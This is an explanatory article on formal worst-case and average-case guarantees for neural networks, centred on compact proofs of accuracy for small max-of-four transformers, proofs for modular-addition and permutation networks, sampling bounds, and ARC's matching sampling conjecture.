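# Worst-case and average-case guarantees for neural networks, and why "average case" is hard to define apart from training

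## What can be guaranteed about a neural network, and what is the average taken over?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. After training, the weights are fixed and the network is as precisely defined as a polynomial, but nobody has a short description of what it does across all the inputs it might receive. In practice, developers test it on some inputs and count the mistakes. A guarantee is a claim about the network's behaviour that also covers untested inputs and rests on grounds that someone else can check.

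Such claims can be worst-case or average-case guarantees. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, provides worst-case guarantees, which hold no matter what the unexamined parts of the network do. An average-case guarantee is weaker, because its estimate is accurate for typical networks but may be badly wrong for a few unusual ones. However, that estimate can take less computation or be closer to the true value. Much of the interest in both kinds comes from AI safety, where the failure that matters may be so rare that no practical amount of testing would find it.

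### The quantity and the bound

Write θ for the weights. Two more things complete the set-up: a distribution D over inputs, and a score f(θ, x) for what the network with weights θ does on input x. The score might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The quantity to guarantee is the expected score,

μ(θ) = E_x[f(θ, x)],

where E_x means the average over inputs x that follow D. For one network this is one number. It is usually out of reach of exact calculation, because the inputs are too many to run.

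An average-case claim includes the distribution over which the average is taken, though people often leave it unstated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly over the wider population, so readers can't tell what a reported accuracy supports without knowing which of the two the evaluator meant.

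A lower bound on μ(θ) is a number b for which b ≤ μ(θ). *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such bounds for small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) that pick the largest of a few numbers. It measures tightness by the ratio b/μ(θ), so a bound is tight when the ratio is near 1. A lower bound of 0 on accuracy takes no work to prove but is vacuous, because it holds for every network. As a proxy for the length of a proof, the paper uses the work needed to check it, measured either by the number of arithmetic operations or by how fast that number grows with the network and its inputs. A proof that takes little work to check is compact, even if finding it took months.

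With enough computation, the bound can always be made tight, since running the network on every possible input makes b equal μ(θ) exactly. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described to Filan versions that take less computation. For example, running a perfectly accurate network on half the inputs and counting the other half as failures gives a valid bound of 50%. The bound rises linearly with the computation used, and the method requires no understanding of the network. However, running every input becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about 17 million four-token inputs, which a computer gets through quickly, but about 10³⁶ twenty-token inputs.

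The ratio b/μ(θ) can make a loose bound look tight when failures are rare. Suppose a network fails on one in a billion inputs and a proof establishes an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The ratio is 0.999, but the proof only limits the failure rate to one in a thousand, which is a million times the true rate.

### Inputs, networks, training runs, questions

The word "average" in "average-case guarantee" can refer to several different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

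An average over inputs is already present in μ(θ). Gross and colleagues write a procedure C that takes weights and returns a number, and then prove that

for every θ: C(θ) ≤ E_x[f(θ, x)].

They run C on the network they care about only afterwards. The right-hand side is an average over inputs, but the claim is worst-case about the network because it begins with "for every θ" and so must hold for any set of weights. The proof must also allow for the worst case within the one network under study, by assuming that whatever it leaves unexplained takes the values that make the score worst. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

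A worst-case guarantee over inputs says that f(θ, x) ≥ b for every x, with no averaging. This is usually what people have in mind when they ask whether an attacker could find an input that breaks the network. The same proof technique can give both average-case and worst-case bounds. Gross explained to Filan that his team splits the inputs into groups, bounds the worst score within each, and then weights the groups by their share of D. Someone who wants a claim about every input can use the bound for the worst group instead of the weighted sum, though it may be far weaker.

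An average over networks needs a distribution P over weights. Let G(θ) be some method's estimate of μ(θ). The guarantee then reads

E_θ[(G(θ) − μ(θ))²] ≤ ε², with θ following P.

The inner average, μ(θ), is over inputs for one network, and the outer expectation averages the method's squared error over networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this form, up to a constant factor, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network that alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. Under the paper's P, every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the network's width.

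Such a guarantee allows exceptions but limits how common they are. If the mean squared error is ε², Markov's inequality implies that a network drawn from P has at most a 1% chance of an error of 10ε or more. This bound offers no protection if someone searches for a network with a large error, or if some process favours such networks without anyone intending it.

The distribution can also come from training. Training is partly random, since the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed s. Write T(s) for the weights that a training algorithm T produces from seed s. The average over training runs is

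E_s[(G(T(s)) − μ(T(s)))²] ≤ ε².

This average has the same form as the average over networks, with P now defined as whatever T produces. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind the work of Wu and colleagues, uses this kind of average in one version of its matching sampling principle, a conjecture that estimates deduced from the weights can do as well as testing with the same amount of compute. That version, in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, also allows the estimator some advice that a second algorithm prepares while it monitors the training.

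The main version of ARC's conjecture averages over questions put to one network. Split the input into a context c, which fixes the question, and a remainder x; for a language model, c could be the opening of a prompt and x the rest of it. The requirement becomes

for every θ there is advice π such that E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[f(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x f(θ, c, x)],

where the right-hand side is the squared error that testing on 1/ε² random values of x would give, averaged over questions. The weights are back under a "for every". What varies at random is the question, and ARC introduced it for a practical reason. With a single question, the advice could just contain the answer. Advice that has to help with a question drawn at random from an enormous set, while being no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, has to describe the network.

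### Quenched and annealed averages

Physicists met a similar ambiguity in spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the couplings between atoms have random strengths. The couplings J stay fixed in any given sample while the atoms' magnetic orientations, the spins, fluctuate. The properties of the sample follow from its free energy, which is proportional to the logarithm of a sum Z(J) over all arrangements of the spins. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, set out two ways to average it:

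quenched: E_J[log Z(J)]

annealed: log E_J[Z(J)]

The quenched average takes the logarithm of Z for each fixed sample, then averages over samples. The annealed average lets couplings and spins fluctuate together, so it averages Z first and then takes the logarithm. It is far easier to compute but usually wrong at low temperatures. For example, suppose Z is 1 in ninety-nine samples out of a hundred and 10¹⁰ in the remaining one. In base 10, the quenched value is 0.1, while the annealed value is about 8 because the one large sample dominates the average of Z.

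According to Castellani and Cavagna, an average over samples describes a particular piece of material when the quantity being averaged is self-averaging, meaning that it settles to the same value in almost every sample as the samples grow. The free energy per atom is self-averaging, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N atoms. A quantity that clusters around two separate values is not self-averaging, and its average describes neither cluster.

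Neural network researchers use both words more loosely than physicists do, calling whatever they hold fixed "quenched" and whatever they average over "annealed". Wu and colleagues call μ(θ) a quenched average because it concerns one particular network on random inputs. They reserve "annealed" for averages over the choice of weights, which deep learning theory studies more often. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) describes the usual practice as holding the training data fixed and averaging over random weights, and does the reverse. It also considers the physicists' stricter sense of the terms, and reports that for the random networks it studies, the logarithm of the average does not even roughly approximate the average of the logarithm.

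The last layer of Wu and colleagues' networks multiplies by random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so the annealed average, which is the output at a given input averaged over all networks, is exactly zero. The quenched average, taken over inputs for one particular network, is not zero. With a single wide hidden layer and the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, it is typically about 0.8 in size, positive for some networks and negative for others. Getting the quenched average right therefore requires looking at the weights, whereas answering "zero" every time gets the annealed average exactly right without learning anything about any network.

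Trained networks do not fit this scheme well. *Annealed averages in spin and matrix models* (Foini and Kurchan, 2022) describes annealed disorder as interactions that can themselves adjust to lower the free energy. A network's weights similarly adjust during training to lower the error. After training they are fixed, like quenched couplings, but they are not independent of the data the network runs on.

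### What testing already provides

Any proposed guarantee has to compete with sampling, also known as the Monte Carlo method: draw n inputs at random from D, run the network on each, and average the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading result. The probability that the sample average misses μ(θ) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerable risk δ gives

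n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and n is about 26,500. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, about 2.65 million.

That formula does not include the number of weights, so a larger network makes each run take more compute but does not require more runs. Even more usefully, for every θ, the estimate is probably good, where "probably" refers to the tester's random draws. Sampling therefore needs no assumption about which networks are typical. The weights do have to be fixed before the draws, since a network trained on the test inputs can score well on them and badly elsewhere. With the weights fixed, sampling takes little compute, does not depend on how the network works, and is valid even for networks that an adversary built. An average-case method that needs a distribution over networks starts at a disadvantage,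 because it has to assume which networks are typical.

Random sampling needs a very large number of inputs to show that failures are rare. Suppose n random inputs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which for large n is about 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3%, and an upper limit of one in a billion requires about three billion such runs. Even at a rate of one in a billion, a system that answers billions of requests can be expected to fail a few times.

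When an event's probability p is below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sampled estimate is less accurate than always guessing zero. The estimate's mean squared error is about p/n, while guessing zero has a squared error of p². Wu and colleagues also note this threshold. They add that training itself relies on samples, so if a dangerous event never appears in the training examples, the finished network may not account for it.

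All these figures depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC treats this assumption as characteristic of reasoning by sampling, in which a tester who sees the same result a hundred times infers that there is some reason for it, without learning what the reason is. Random draws from D justify the inference for further inputs from D, with the probability given by Hoeffding's inequality. They don't justify it for inputs from elsewhere, and the conditions of use often differ from those of testing. A tester who knew the reason might be able to work out whether it still applied.

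### Which networks are typical?

A worst-case proof covers every network, and sampling covers every network with high probability. An average-case guarantee over networks covers only the networks that some distribution P makes likely, so its usefulness depends on the choice of P. For example, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The trained transformers had an average accuracy of 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. With independent random weights, the same architecture has an average accuracy of 1 in 64, because no answer has an advantage over the other 63. The architecture, task and input distribution are the same in both cases. An estimator that always returned 0.9992 would be very accurate on average over training runs but very inaccurate on average over random weights.

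An average-case guarantee for a trained network needs a distribution P over networks under which that network is typical, but the weights alone don't determine P. Independent Gaussian weights are easy to specify and prove theorems about, but they describe a network before training, and Wu and colleagues claim good guarantees for their method only in that case. Taking P to be the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces fits the networks people use. The guarantee then depends on information outside the network, so two identical files of weights could have different guarantees if different training procedures produced them. It is unclear which distribution to use, or whether anyone can specify it without specifying the training.

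## How can a short proof bound a network's accuracy?

A worst-case proof doesn't require deciding which networks are typical, but it can be impossibly long if it relies on brute force, running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues tested whether knowing how a network works could shorten the proof, using the simplest case they could find.

### The networks and what they compute

The test case is their set of 151 networks that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with all 64⁴ sequences equally likely. Each network is a one-layer transformer with no MLP and a single attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the input. At the last position, the network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

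Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total, and took under an hour on an ordinary processor.

Apart from some small terms that depend on position, the scores follow a simple formula. For an input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄,

scores = α₁·V(t₁) + α₂·V(t₂) + α₃·V(t₃) + α₄·V(t₄) + U(t₄).

V(t) and U(t) are lists of 64 numbers, one for each possible answer, that anyone can compute from the weights. The α's are shares of attention, which are positive and add up to 1. The term U(t₄) comes from the direct path between the last number and the output, which bypasses the attention head.

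Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. This network has learned a short one. It gives larger numbers more attention, and each step up in value multiplies a number's share by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. V(t) then copies the number t to the output by making its score about 22 points higher, on average, than the other scores. The largest number therefore tends to get the most attention and the highest score.

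Inputs are hard when other numbers in the sequence are close to the maximum. In the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the single 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest. With the average figures above, copying puts 50 ahead by only about 1.5 points. The entries of U are typically about 2.5 in size, so the direct path could change the answer. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this hardly affects accuracy because only about one sequence in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6.

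### A program and an argument

This description is only approximately true of any of the 151 networks, so it proves nothing on its own. Gross and colleagues therefore pair the program C, which turns weights into a number, with an argument Q that, for any weights, this number is at most the true accuracy. The full proof for one network is Q plus a step-by-step record of running C on that network. Q is the same for every network and much shorter than the list of weights, so the record of C makes up nearly all of the proof's length. The number of operations in C can therefore be used to approximate that length.

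Because Q covers all weights, a wrong idea about how a network works cannot produce a false bound. If someone ran C on a network that picks the smallest number, the result would be close to zero. Understanding the network only helps people write a C that takes few operations and still returns a high bound.

The length does not include the work of finding the proof, which can be far greater than the work of checking it. Factoring is similar, since the factors of a large number may take years to find but can be checked with one multiplication. Leaving out the work of finding the proof makes sense for a guarantee that someone else has to check.

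The proofs also don't account for the rounding that computers do, because Q treats the weights and scores as exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to future work, saying that existing methods should be able to bound it.

### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation. They overwrite the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation, for example with zeros or values from a different input, and see whether the network still works. In pessimal ablation, the replacement is the most harmful value those parts could take. If the network's answer is still right, it must also be right with the actual values.

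For example, suppose that for some group of inputs, attention and copying put the right answer at least 10 points ahead, and the direct path takes away at most 4 points, whichever of the 64 possible numbers comes last. The network must then be right for all 64, so one comparison replaces 64 checks. If the lead is only 3 points, however, C has to count the whole group as failures, even if the network fails for just one or two of the 64.

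Every proof shorter than brute force makes this trade-off. Larger groups require fewer operations, but their worst cases are further from what the network does on most of their members. A good explanation of the network helps by suggesting groups whose members the network handles in nearly the same way.

### Brute force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C. One is brute force, one is a cubic proof, and the other 100 are sub-cubic proofs that combine a set of shortcuts in different ways. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the amount of computation grows with the size of the vocabulary, which is 64 here. The table compares brute force, the cubic proof and the main sub-cubic proof, with bounds averaged over 151 networks. It also includes a harder version of the task, finding the largest of twenty numbers, for which they trained another 151 networks.

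| Proof | Facts about the network that shorten it | Operations, four numbers | Accuracy bound, four numbers | Operations, twenty numbers | Accuracy bound, twenty numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 0.995 (estimated by sampling) |
| Cubic | The right answer comes from attending to one number, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2²⁹ | 0.884 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention rises with a number's size, almost regardless of the last number | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2²⁴ | 0.561 |

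The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and gives up less than five percentage points of accuracy. Most of this reduction is possible because attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 31, 50, 7, for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. A simplified version keeps 50 as the largest and 7 as the last, and uses at most one of 12 and 31, as in 12, 12, 50, 7 or 31, 31, 50, 7. Roughly, a mixture of 12s and 31s can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the network passes the checks on all the simplified versions, it must also be right on the original.

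The simplest form of this argument uses the fact that a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, but it gives a useless bound. If the α's could take any values, all the attention could go to a wrong number, and the bound would be 0%. Q therefore relies on a stronger result that accounts for how the attention formula ties each α to the numbers in the sequence.

C then goes through the combinations of largest number, last number and one other number. There are at most 64³ of these, about 262,000, and for each one C also varies how many copies of the other number appear. C computes the lists V and U only once, so each check takes little computation. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because C always assumes the most harmful ordering and counts a sequence as a failure whenever one of its simplified versions fails.

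Gross told Filan that this step needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and that the proof treats everything else as error. That was enough to stop the computation from growing exponentially with the length of the input. For twenty numbers, the cubic proof takes under two minutes, while brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

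A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it must use more facts about how attention works. Attention rises with a number's size and barely depends on the last number, so all numbers well below the largest get little attention. C can therefore treat them as one group and use the worst case for whatever the network copies from them.

This shortcut works only for numbers at least some gap g below the largest. If another number is closer than that, C counts the sequence as a failure without checking it. The share of sequences with no number that close is ((65 − g)/64)⁴, which is about 83% for g = 4. A proof that required a gap of 4 for every sequence would therefore lower its accuracy bound by about 17 percentage points through these automatic failures alone.

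Taking worst cases separately also weakens the bound, because the worst values of two parts may never occur together. Suppose two terms both depend on the largest number in the sequence. The first is 0 for some values of that number and 10 for others, and the second is about 10 when the first is 0 and about 0 when the first is 10. Their sum is always about 10, but adding their separate minimums gives about 0. Before taking any minimum, Gross and colleagues compute the second term's average for each value of the largest number, add it to the first term, and subtract it from the second. The first term is then always about 10, and the second contains only small variations. This "mean+diff trick" avoids most of the loss. Without it, the sub-cubic bound drops from 0.702 to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

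Some other sub-cubic strategies save computation by approximating the matrices that produce the attention scores. Their bounds are generally even lower, because C has to allow for many small approximation errors adding up in the worst possible way.

Sampling is a stronger alternative to the cubic proof than brute force is, since about 26,500 random inputs would very probably give a closer estimate of the network's accuracy. The proof's bound is looser but certain, and the proof also identifies groups of inputs on which the network cannot fail.

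### Modular addition

The networks in these experiments have no MLP, but most transformers do, and an MLP is harder to summarise because the nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications prevent them from being combined into a single matrix. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, looked for a short proof about a small transformer whose main component is an MLP with 512 neurons. The network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they used brute force to confirm what happened in between, running the network on every input.

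The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a handful of frequencies k. Combining the two inputs gives the angle k(a+b)/2, and the MLP has to double this to k(a+b). Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has an offset φᵢ on the input side and almost exactly twice that offset on the output side. Adding up the neurons' contributions to the score of an answer c then approximates an integral:

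∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles in a school exercise on estimating the area under a curve. Its offset fixes where the rectangle takes its height, and its weights fix the width.

Yip and colleagues first separate out the linear part of ReLU, which they can handle exactly. The slope of the curve then never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. They sum these limits over the rectangles and add a small correction for offsets that are not exactly doubled, which bounds the error of the whole approximation. The sum does not involve a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons is enough to bound the error for every input and every answer.

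For the network they studied most closely, the bound on the error is between 0.48 and 0.70 of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error is between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is not vacuous, because it is below 1, but it is more than ten times the actual error. It is also a weaker kind of result than the bounds in the table above, because it limits how much the MLP's output differs from the integral but does not establish what fraction of answers the network gets right.

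Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, including this one. The explanation requires every neuron to have the same main frequency on its input and output sides, which was true in 100 of the networks. Those 100 networks have 358 main frequencies in total. The integral was a close approximation for 295 of these, with a median error bound of 0.40, compared with 0.85 from a naive calculation.

### Combining permutations

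Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their main example is the group S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, out of 14,400 possible pairs, and has to output x⋆y, the single rearrangement that combines them. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network, so the proofs were also a way to compare explanations.

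Their version of C takes a second input, a string π that describes how the network is supposed to work, like the advice in ARC's conjecture. The result must be a valid lower bound for every θ and every π, so nobody can cheat by writing the accuracy into π. A mistaken or misleading π can only make the bound worse. C uses π to build an idealised network and computes how far its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. It then bounds how much the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be right.

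The first of these calculations takes very little compute because of a symmetry. In the idealised network, the score of an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. For the right answer, that combination is always the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. The lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so C only has to compute it once.

The comparison with the real network has no such shortcut, and Gross told Filan that essentially all of the proof deals with these error terms. As a result, the whole proof runs only about three times faster than brute force. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained on S₅. Using only the earlier teams' explanations, they could not get a useful bound with less work than brute force.

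### From toy tasks to language

In March 2025, Gross told Filan about a roughly four-week-old project to apply the approach to small language models. The project uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers at once as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A proof would first calculate the model's performance as if the crosscoder's description were exact. It would then bound the description's error, which includes checking how much the features in each pair interfere with each other.

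Gross thought the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, and he had not worked out whether such a proof would take fewer operations than brute force. The practical aim was to find out which interactions between features would add the most error to a proof, because the explanation of the model is least complete there.

### Does a short proof require understanding?

Gross told Filan that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" "understanding-complete". "Complete" comes from complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Gross claims that nobody can find a reasonably short proof with a good bound without understanding the network, and that such a proof provides understanding.

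To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues count how many numbers a proof leaves to be filled in by exhaustive checking. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which is 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. Shorter proofs leave less unexplained here, but this is weak evidence that proof length and understanding are linked, because the researchers derived their shortcuts from their explanation of the network, which made such a link likely from the start.

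A better test is to hold the proof fixed and vary the network. Some sub-cubic proofs approximate attention as if it depended only on a number's size. This approximation is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the bounds are tighter where it is more accurate. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. Proof length stays the same, so a more accurate explanation seems to lead to a better bound. Across all the proof strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds, because researchers used the extra understanding to shorten the proofs.

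The results on permutations support the same conclusion, since a more complete explanation gave useful bounds where the earlier ones had not. However, the same team built all the proofs, and their failure to get a bound from an explanation does not show that nobody could. The proof for modular addition exposed a gap in understanding. Gross said his team knows which points on the curve the network uses, but not why those points approximate the integral so well. The error bound is loose because of this gap.

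The cubic proof fits the claim poorly, because it made the largest saving but needed only the insight that the answer comes from attending to one number. A proof can thus be millions of times shorter than brute force and still reveal little about how a network works. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Yip and colleagues, however, discovered that in networks researchers thought they understood, most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer on inputs where the main signal is faint.

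These experiments support only the claim that when people write such proofs by hand, the quality of their explanation limits the bound they can get. They do not show that people can learn from every short proof. An automated search might find short proofs that nobody can interpret, and because "understanding" has no formal definition, nobody can prove otherwise. The question matters because one use Gross has in mind is to have AI systems explain networks and to grade each explanation by the length and tightness of the proof it leads to. He thinks this target is hard to game because a false explanation cannot produce a good bound.

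Gross told Filan that he did not expect compact proofs about the models companies currently deploy, unless the proof amounts to running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word. He was more hopeful if developers were willing to retrain a model to match a partial explanation of it. That would be difficult and expensive, but he saw no fundamental obstacle.

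## Why are worst-case bounds looser and costlier than typical behaviour?

Suppose a total contains 1,024 errors, each of size 0.01 and unknown sign. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 10.24. If the signs are independent coin tosses, most of the errors cancel and the sum is typically about 0.32, because its typical size grows with the square root of the number of errors. The chance that all 1,024 signs are the same is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

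A worst-case proof must allow for a total error of 10.24 unless it shows why the errors cancel. The tiny probability of reaching that total doesn't show this, because it treats the signs as coin tosses, and training doesn't set them that way. The proof could instead check every sign and add up the errors, but this would make it long.

### A product of four random matrices

In a neural network, errors multiply as well as add. The attention head in the max-of-four transformers computes its scores by multiplying four matrices, of sizes 64×32, 32×32, 32×32 and 32×64, to get a 64×64 table with one score for each combination of the last number and a number the head might attend to. As an illustration, we can fill the four matrices with independent random entries that have mean zero and typical size δ.

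Each entry of the table is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Each term is a product of four random entries, so its typical size is δ⁴ and its sign is random. A typical entry of the table is therefore about √32,768 · δ⁴, or 181δ⁴.

We can bound an entry of the table without multiplying the matrices by tracking lengths, where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each entry combines one row of the first matrix, the two middle matrices and one column of the last. It is at most the product of the row's length, the column's length and, for each middle matrix, the largest factor by which that matrix can multiply a list's length. The row and the column each have a length of about 5.7δ.

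The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and no matrix can stretch a list by more than this. For a random 32×32 matrix it is about 32δ, which gives a bound of 32,768δ⁴. That is 181 times the typical entry, and the same as if all 32,768 terms had the same sign. The operator norm is the most the matrix can stretch any list. It is about 11.3δ here, so the bound falls to about 4,096δ⁴, or 23 times the typical entry. This bound is still loose because it can be reached only if the row points in the direction that the first middle matrix stretches most, and the result points in the direction that the next one stretches most.

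Tighter bounds take more computation. Frobenius norms require one pass over the weights, while the computation for operator norms grows with the cube of the matrix width. Multiplying the matrices out gives every entry exactly, but takes the most computation when the vocabulary is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, the three methods take roughly a hundred million, several billion and 2.5 trillion multiplications.

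The gap widens as more matrices are multiplied. Each extra 32×32 matrix makes the Frobenius bound 5.7 times looser relative to the typical entry, and the operator-norm bound 2 times looser. With ten middle matrices instead of two, the Frobenius bound would be about 190 million times the typical entry, and the operator-norm bound about 5,800 times.

### The noise in a trained attention head

Trained matrices contain a learned pattern as well as noise, so Gross and colleagues first separated the two using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a list of row values multiplied by a list of column values, and its singular value measures its strength. In the trained attention tables, the strongest pattern is the rule that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is. Its singular value is about 7,800, and the next largest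 is about 13.

Gross and his team removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices and calculated those patterns' contribution exactly. The small remainders in the weights, called structureless noise, look random, and no known explanation covers them. Gross told Filan he thought the network performs better without this noise, but a proof about the actual network has to show that the noise is harmless.

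In the most closely examined network, the noise is small compared with the effect of a number's value on its attention score. For any given last number, the noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. In the same units, increasing a number by one, such as from 49 to 50, raises its score by about 7. The table gives upper bounds on the noise from several methods, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the width.

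| How the proof bounds the noise | How the work grows | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | V²d | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply out some of them, then add up worst cases over the 32 internal dimensions | Vd² | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the product | Vd² | 10.7 |
| Largest singular value of each remainder, multiplied together | Vd² | 43 |
| Add up worst cases through all four remainders in turn | Vd | 97 |
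| Frobenius norms of all four remainders | Vd | 2,732 |

A bound of 5.67 is useful because it is less than one step in value. A bound of 97 equals about 14 steps, so a proof that uses it cannot show that the largest number gets the most attention if another number is within 13 of it. The proof therefore cannot cover about 60% of all sequences. The Frobenius bound equals about 390 steps, although two numbers can differ by at most 63.

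### What better error bounds are worth

These differences carry over to the proofs of accuracy. The main sub-cubic proof calculates the attention noise exactly and guarantees an average accuracy of 0.702. A "low-rank" proof calculates only the leading patterns exactly and bounds the rest. If it bounds the rest using only their largest singular value, its average accuracy bound is 0.284. The singular value measures the strength of the strongest leftover pattern but not its location, so the proof must assume that the pattern falls entirely on the two numbers whose scores it compares.

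The low-rank bound rises to 0.675 when the proof handles the same noise with what Gross and colleagues call the "max row-diff trick". An attention score is a sum over 32 internal dimensions. For each dimension, the proof multiplies the actual size of the last number's entry by the largest difference between any two numbers' entries, then adds the 32 results. This still assumes that the worst case occurs in all 32 dimensions at once, but it uses far more information about the weights than a single norm does.

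The "quadratic" proofs apply this trick to each attention matrix in turn, without multiplying the matrices together. The computation needed to bound the attention noise then grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but the average accuracy bound drops to 0.316. The accuracy bound is even more sensitive to how the proof handles the direct path from the last number to the output. Bounding that path with singular values alone gives an accuracy bound of about 0.0000034, or 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, whereas the row-diff trick gives 0.633.

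At this size, the low-rank proof takes about twice as many operations as the main sub-cubic proof, because the vocabulary is only twice the model's width. With a larger vocabulary, the low-rank proof would save computation on the attention part, but it would still have to multiply out the matrices in the part that deals with copying. Gross and his team found no efficient way to bound that part.

The "mean+diff" trick roughly doubles the main sub-cubic bound by exposing a cancellation between two terms. It takes little compute because the researchers knew that both terms depend on the largest number. They know of no similar shared variable that would explain why the attention noise stays small.

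### Does the noise have an explanation?

To test whether the four remainders had any structure, Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random values of the same typical size, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference in scores was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained network's 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so its noise has some structure. The errors are larger when both numbers are large. They suspect this is because a large maximum tends to have a wider lead over the next number, so errors there do less damage during training.

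Treating the remainders as random would therefore have underestimated the noise by about 30%, while the best bound that avoids multiplying everything out overestimated it by a factor of three. The first estimate is closer, but underestimating the noise is the dangerous error, and it could not have been detected from the estimate alone.

Gross and his co-authors speculate that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why random errors fail to build up. If they are right, the errors stay small because of many unrelated coincidences, and a proof would have to check them one by one. In that case, better interpretability would not close the gap between worst-case bounds and typical behaviour.

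Gross gave Filan an analogy from biology. Someone can explain how a person grows by describing the processes that cause growth. To prove that the person will grow, they would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts as a poison, even one that kills in minute doses. Researchers who interpret networks mostly study the mechanisms that produce a behaviour and spend little time showing that nothing else interferes.

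### Non-linear functions multiply the cases

Gross acknowledged to Filan that multiplying out matrices is computationally feasible, even for a vocabulary of 50,000. The task is much harder when non-linear functions come between the matrices, as they do in an MLP.

Earlier verification methods rely largely on interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. Splitting the calculation into two cases, x positive and x negative, gives the right answer.

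However, each neuron whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases. The MLP that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, which allows up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of signs. The network has only 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs, so at most that many combinations occur. The obvious way to find them is by brute force, running the network on every pair. The integral that Yip and colleagues used avoids this enumeration.

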